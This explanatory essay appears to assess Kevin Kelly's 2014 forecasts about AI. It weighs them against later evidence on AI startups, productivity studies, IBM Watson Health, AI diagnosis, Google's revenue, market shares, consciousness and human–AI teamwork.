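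The figures above have the same weakness. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by searching their descriptions for keywords. Voronoi (2025) found that about 80 percent of one year's Y Combinator companies had "AI" in their name or description, compared with 15 percent five years earlier, but a company can easily change its description. The labels can also miss companies that do use AI. A delivery company that used machine learning to plan its routes in 2016 had added AI to X in Kelly's sense, but the databases probably listed it as a delivery company.

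American regulators have since pursued some of the clearer cases. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their personal data to make its investment predictions. That September the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether the program performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

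At least one startup may have only claimed to add AI. Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million, was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC accused Saniger of fraud, alleging that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines filled in the checkout forms by hand.

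A handful of prosecutions is weak evidence of how common such claims are. Outright fakery has probably become rarer since 2019, if only because renting a capable model now costs less than hiring people to imitate one. The more common problem today may be products that use real AI but add little to what customers can already get from a chatbot.

### Did adding AI pay?

Adding AI clearly helps with some tasks. Stanford HAI summarises studies that found productivity gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. The gains are largest where the work is structured and easy to measure, and smaller where it needs more reasoning. Stanford HAI calls the evidence for the economy as a whole early and mixed.

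The best-known negative result came from MIT's NANDA project in 2025. *The GenAI Divide* reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The 95 percent failure figure is much less damning than it sounds, because it includes every organisation that never tried the tools. For AI tools built for a particular business task, 60 percent of organisations had considered one, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use with a lasting, measurable effect. About one in four organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software. The sample was small and not random, and NANDA was developing infrastructure for AI agents, which the report favoured as a remedy. Tools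 bought from outside partners succeeded about twice as often as those that companies built themselves. This supports Kelly's forecast, since it means there was a real market for startups that had already added AI to existing business tasks.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is stronger evidence. They surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. However, executives may be poor judges of AI's effects, and most of the period they reported on came before AI agents could do much useful work.

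Experiments avoid the problem of self-reporting, but their results go out of date. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. AI made them 19 percent slower, although they thought it had made them faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its February 2026 results pointed to a speed-up. But METR considered these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and those who stayed away were probably the ones AI helped most.

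It is harder to say whether AI makes money for the startups that add it. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, told CNBC in 2025 that the whole winter batch was growing by 10 percent a week. At that rate a company would triple in 12 weeks, but from a tiny base, and Tan didn't specify what was growing. AI companies are also more likely than others to raise a second round, according to Kyle Stanford and colleagues, though this reflects investors' confidence rather than profits. The same analysts warn that even if AI succeeds, a few companies will take most of the returns, and many investors who paid high prices will lose money. It took ten years for a third of the companies in Y Combinator's 2016 batch to close, so the AI-heavy batches are too young to judge.

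### Watson, Scanadu and medical diagnosis

Kelly opened his essay by describing a test of Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. At IBM's laboratory, he gave it the symptoms of an illness he had once caught in India, and it correctly put the parasite *Giardia* at the top of its list. Most earlier diagnostic programs had been "pathetic failures", Kelly wrote, "but Watson really works." He based this on a single case whose answer he already knew, and a gut parasite is a fairly obvious guess for a traveller to India.

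IBM made medicine Watson's main business, set up a Watson Health division in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data. Its most prominent products advised on cancer treatment rather than diagnosis. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on one such project and shelved it without putting it into regular use. Another product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and attributed them to training on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones.

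Kelly expected increasing returns from Watson too, but more users did not make Watson for Oncology better. It relied on the preferences of doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, and did not learn from the results of patients treated elsewhere. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and products to an investment firm, Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

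Scanadu, the startup in Kelly's example, did no better. It was building the Scout, a small device held to the forehead to measure temperature, heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. The company raised about $1.7 million from the public in 2013 and sent devices to its backers as part of a research study. It never got Food and Drug Administration approval to sell the Scout, and in 2017 it switched off the ones people already had. The company renamed itself inui Health, won clearance for a urine test that users read with a phone, and sold itself to a competitor, Healthy.io, in 2020.

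Medical diagnosis was a promising X, but the two efforts Kelly picked failed. AI diagnosis has since improved considerably. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

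In an earlier version, which Microsoft described in June 2025, one language model played a panel of five doctors. The first kept a ranked list of possible diseases, the second chose tests, the third argued against the leading theory, the fourth watched the cost, and the fifth checked the others' work. A separate model held the case file and released a finding only when asked. Critics objected that the physicians it was compared with, who scored 20 percent, had not been allowed to look anything up, an objection that the new comparison answers.

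The emergency cases are more useful because the journal chooses its cases for being baffling, and a general physician would normally call a specialist for them. The 36 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often such doctors are right in practice. Both sets also use written files instead of live patients, and the files contain a clear answer to every question.

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Those using the models often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024.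 A system that asks its own questions, as MAI-DxO does, might avoid part of the problem.

The trial bears on the forecast by Alan Greene, Scanadu's chief medical officer, that children born in 2014 would rarely need a doctor for a diagnosis as adults. A child born in October 2014 turns 18 in October 2032, so the forecast has nearly six years left. AI is now largely accurate enough to meet it, at least on written cases, but permission to use AI without a doctor has barely begun. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 with the warning that it was not intended for diagnosis. The same month, Utah began letting Doctronic, a startup, use AI to renew some routine prescriptions, for which a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

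## Did AI take the form he described, from the suppliers he expected?

Kelly expected AI to be a dull background utility made up of specialized systems, but the AI most people know is a chatbot that will discuss almost anything. His forecast of how many companies would supply AI was closer, though those companies did not become its suppliers in the way he described.

### Google: search still earns more than AI

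Kelly predicted that AI would be Google's main product by 2024. He traced this forecast to a party in about 2002, where he asked Larry Page, one of the company's founders, what Google could gain from offering free web search. "Oh, we're really making an AI," Page replied. By 2014 Google had bought 14 AI and robotics companies. Kelly thought Google was using search to improve its AI, though most observers would have guessed the reverse. He reasoned that every query and click helped train the AI.

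Measured by revenue, that prediction was wrong. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $198.1 billion of its $350.0 billion in revenue, or 57 percent, from "Google Search & other". Google Cloud, which includes AI services, brought in 12 percent. Search's share was almost the same in the final quarter, at 56 percent (Alphabet, 2025).

Kelly's forecast holds up better against the book's later date of 2026. Kadoa's *Google Search Is Less Than 50% of Alphabet's Revenue* (2026) reports that search made up 49.7 percent of revenue from July to September, the first quarter below half since Alphabet began reporting it separately. Cloud's share had reached 24.1 percent. Half is an arbitrary threshold, though, and the search figure also includes advertising in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store. Search revenue still grew 12 percent in a year, while revenue from everything else grew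 40 percent.

Even if all of Cloud counted as AI, which is generous because it also sells storage and office software, it would earn less than half as much as search. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $30.71 billion for Cloud, up 103 percent in a year, and $63.35 billion for search. If both kept growing at those rates, Cloud would catch up after $t$ years, where

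$$30.71 \times 2.03^{t} = 63.35 \times 1.12^{t}, \qquad t \approx 1.2$$

That would be around the end of 2027. Cloud is unlikely to keep doubling every year, but Kelly's prediction may still come true a few years late.

He has a better case if "main product" means what people use. Google now puts written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its links, and offers a chatbot-like version of search called AI Mode. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described them as "one seamless search experience". *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) reports that people's questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches. The separate Gemini app has 1 billion users. Search and AI are now hard to separate in Google's search product, so the 2026 forecast is defensible if judged by use, though it is wrong by revenue.

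Kelly's reasoning held up less well than his forecast. He argued that Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than AI to improve search. But search has helped Google's AI mainly by funding it, and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

### Three suppliers, but not because of their users

Kelly expected two or three companies to dominate, and three do in one important market, selling businesses access to language models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on this access, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, for a total of 88 percent. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so its ranking of the three may be biased, but any bias would affect their combined share less.

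Chinese companies complicate the count because many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Menlo put these models at about 1 percent of businesses' use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of traffic on average over the year to late 2025, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its figure is probably too high for the whole market. Neither figure includes most of the copies people run themselves. A free model a few months behind the best also limits what the leaders can charge, even if few businesses switch to it.

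Kelly's explanation was increasing returns, in which more users improve a product and a better product attracts more users. This fits search quite well. In *The Future of Search* (2025), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes that when people click on a link and come straight back to the results, it suggests that the link was no use. A search engine with more users collects more of these signals. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had 89.2 percent of general search in the United States. The court also blamed Google's deals to be the default search engine, including one that paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. It later ordered Google to share search data with rivals, which makes sense only if such data helps.

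OpenAI had no search engine and hardly any users when it built its early language models. It trained them to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, which other companies could also collect. It took their design, called the transformer, from the paper Google's researchers had published. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said he saw its importance the day after the paper came out. Google had similarly given away an earlier advantage. In 2004 two of its engineers described MapReduce, their system for spreading a task over thousands of cheap computers, and outsiders soon built a free equivalent called Hadoop.

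Anthropic is an even clearer counterexample. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, when Google already had billions of users. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. OpenAI had far more users throughout, so under Kelly's theory it should have overwhelmed Anthropic.

A popular model can also help its competitors through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and train a small Meta model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's did, but was far less capable overall. In Kelly's loop, users benefit the company that serves them. He did not consider that competitors could use the product's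 outputs to train their own models.

User data may matter more now that models work as agents. A company that sees millions of programming tasks succeed or fail has valuable training examples, though AI developers reveal little about how much these help. But the most obvious barrier to newcomers is money. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, plus $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Very few companies could match that. The oligarchy Kelly predicted may well emerge, but because of the cost of building models rather than the advantage of user data.

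### Specialists and general-purpose models

Kelly predicted that by October 2024, 99 percent of the AI that people interact with, "directly or indirectly", would be specialists. By that month ChatGPT, which can write a poem, correct a spreadsheet and explain a rash, had about 250 million users a week. The forecast was far off for the AI that people knowingly used.

The forecast may still be right, because it included AI that people interact with "indirectly." A recommendation system scores hundreds of possible posts or videos before it shows someone a few, and a spam filter checks every message that arrives. If every such decision is counted, specialist systems probably did make up 99 percent of the AI in an ordinary person's day, though nobody has measured it. But by that count the forecast was already true when Kelly made it in 2014, so it predicted no change. He also predicted that specialists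 would do most of AI's commercial work, which is easier to judge. That looks wrong for writing, programming and customer service, where businesses now mostly use general-purpose models.

Of his main examples of specialized AI, driving has held up best. The system that steers a Waymo robotaxi does not write essays, and passengers don't need it to. His other main example, a program that translates between any two languages and does little else, has held up poorly. In December 2025 Google began using Gemini, its general-purpose model, to improve Google Translate.

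Translation also played a part in the origins of general-purpose models, a history Kelly later simplified. In his memo for The Technium, he wrote that the inventors of today's language models were trying to make translation software and were completely surprised when "bits of reasoning" emerged. This treats two groups as one, though the Google team behind the transformer did test it mainly on translation. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, used the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." To translate "it" into French, a program must work out whether the word refers to the animal, which is masculine, or the street, which is feminine. MacKenzie recounts that Google Translate was still choosing the street, a mistake the transformer was much less likely to make.

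From GPT-1 in 2018 onward, OpenAI's researchers used the transformer more broadly, training models on ordinary text and testing them on several kinds of task, such as answering questions. In 2019 they found that GPT-2 could translate a little French, but badly, even though they hadn't trained it to translate and had tried to remove foreign-language pages from its training data. This ability came from a general language model, which is almost the reverse of Kelly's story.

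In February 2026 Kelly again bet on specialised AI. Protein design should be a good test of that bet, because biologists have built excellent narrow models for it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five target molecules. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a *Nature* news report summarised by UA.News. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so both kinds of AI contributed to the result.

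Kelly expected something similar elsewhere in his memo. He thought commercial AIs would contain dozens of kinds of intelligence and exist alongside hundreds of separate "species" for jobs such as driving. This is more plausible than the 99 percent forecast. Specialists would still have many uses, but a general-purpose model may decide when to use them.

### "Consciousness-free" AI

No major company sells its best AI as "consciousness-free", and some of the most popular products imitate people. Chatbots speak in the first person and store details about their users' lives. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer invented friends and partners. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises parents, 72 percent of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion.

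Kelly had expected customers to pay extra for an AI with no inner life, but some ChatGPT customers were paying for one that seemed to have a personality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost something warmer, in some cases a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has made the best-known argument for something like Kelly's preference. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warned that developers could soon build AI that seems conscious by combining existing techniques, such as long-term memory, an appealing personality and claims about its own experiences. He found no good evidence that current models are conscious, but he worried that people would believe they were, become attached to them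 and campaign for their rights. He therefore wanted companies to design AI that doesn't seem conscious.

Kelly feared that a conscious machine would do its job worse, whereas Suleyman is concerned about the effect on people, even if the machine feels nothing. A product built to Suleyman's design could truthfully carry Kelly's label only if its maker knew that it was not conscious.

Anthropic, one of the leading sellers of premium AI, is openly unsure whether its models are conscious, though Kelly expected sellers to rule this out in their advertisements. In April 2025 it began a research programme on "model welfare" to study whether its models might have interests that deserve moral consideration. That August it let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models could be harmed. The company said it was highly uncertain whether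 they had any moral status.

Kelly was more accurate in expecting much of AI to be invisible, and he took that idea further in a September 2026 talk in China. According to Sina, he predicted that each person will deal with one or two chief assistants, which will direct hundreds or thousands of agents in the background. He expects most tokens, the fragments of words that models take in and produce, to pass between agents without anyone reading them. This is the reasoning behind his forecast that 99 percent of AI will not deal with people directly.

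In the same talk, however, he forecast an agent that is always on, probably in a pair of smart glasses. It would see and hear what its owner does, read their messages and perhaps know them better than they know themselves. Kelly said that people would then be in a relationship with AI rather than using it as a tool. Even if many other agents work out of sight, this one would not fit his description of AI as "supremely boring".

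### Centaurs in chess and at work

For chess, Kelly relied on the 2014 Freestyle Battle, in which centaurs (teams of humans and programs) won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. The centaurs' lead was modest, at 56 percent of the 95 wins. They could also consult several programs and choose between them, so the results do not show how the same programs would have done with a simple rule for choosing and no human.

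Chess programs then improved so much that human advice became less useful. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected to the conditions DeepMind had set for Stockfish, but later programs were stronger still. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, almost all top games now end in draws. A human partner may do no harm at that level but can add very little.

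His point about unaided players is better supported, since grandmasters train with programs and have learned new ideas from them. The doubling in the number of grandmasters is weaker evidence because they keep the title for life, so the total would rise even if standards stayed the same.

Outside chess, Kelly made two claims that need separate tests. One is that AI helps people do better than they would alone. The other is that a human and an AI together beat *either* of them alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested both in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. For the second claim, they compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone:

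$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \max(\bar{x}_{\text{human}},\ \bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

Here each $\bar{x}$ is an average score, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. A positive $g$ means the team did better than its best member. On average, $g$ was −0.23, so teams did somewhat worse than their best member. They did clearly better than humans alone, by 0.64.

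Working together improved on the humans' score when the humans were better than the AI to begin with ($g$ = 0.46), but adding a human lowered the score when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). This is probably because people who know more than the AI can tell when to ignore it, while people who know less overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Teams did worst on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews. They seemed to do better on creative tasks, such as writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

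Most of those experiments used older and narrower AI than today's, but later studies with language models have found a similar pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, and the doctors scored 76 percent with GPT-4's help and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, is more encouraging. They had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But they didn't test AI on its own, so the experiment supports only the claim that AI improves people's work.

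Kelly was right about that claim, but he was wrong to treat the centaur's lead over the machine as lasting. That lead depends on the human contributing useful knowledge that the machine lacks, and in chess that advantage soon disappeared.

In 2014, Kelly described teamwork in which the AI suggested moves and the human chose between them. In his September 2026 talk, he said that his son and other AI engineers each manage six to ten agents. The agents write the code, while the engineers set the goals, check the results and correct mistakes. He also said that some heavy users had become 20 to 30 percent more productive but were working longer hours. These are anecdotes from people unusually good at using AI. But if he is right, the human's role is shifting from choosing the next step to deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough.

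### Kelly's forecasts in 2026

In February 2026, almost ten years after *The Inevitable* came out, Kelly reviewed the book's twelve forces for the Motley Fool, an American investment-advice company. The forces, none of which has a deadline, include cognifying, sharing, filtering, tracking and remixing.

His talk that September was easier to hold him to. The deadlines below count from 22 September 2026, the day he spoke.

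| New forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|
| AI doctors become part of most people's daily lives | September 2028 |
| Always-on personal agents appear | September 2029 |
| 99 percent of AI has no direct contact with people | September 2031 |
| More money flows through agents than through the human economy | September 2031 |
| Exoskeletons, wearable frames that assist movement, become common | September 2031 |
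| Humanoid robots mature | About 2036 |

Kelly hedged most of these with "may" and said they could be wrong. He also expected a small, brief AI bubble but gave no date for it, and he thought manual workers might be among the first to wear smart glasses.

The forecast about money is the boldest and the least clear. If an agent buys groceries with its owner's money, the payment could count toward the human economy or the agent economy. Currency trading already turns over more than $9 trillion a day, and ordinary software places many of those trades without a person approving each one. Counting that software as agents would make the forecast nearly true already. If the forecast covers only purchases that an AI agent chooses and pays for, agents would have to take over most of the world's spending within five years.
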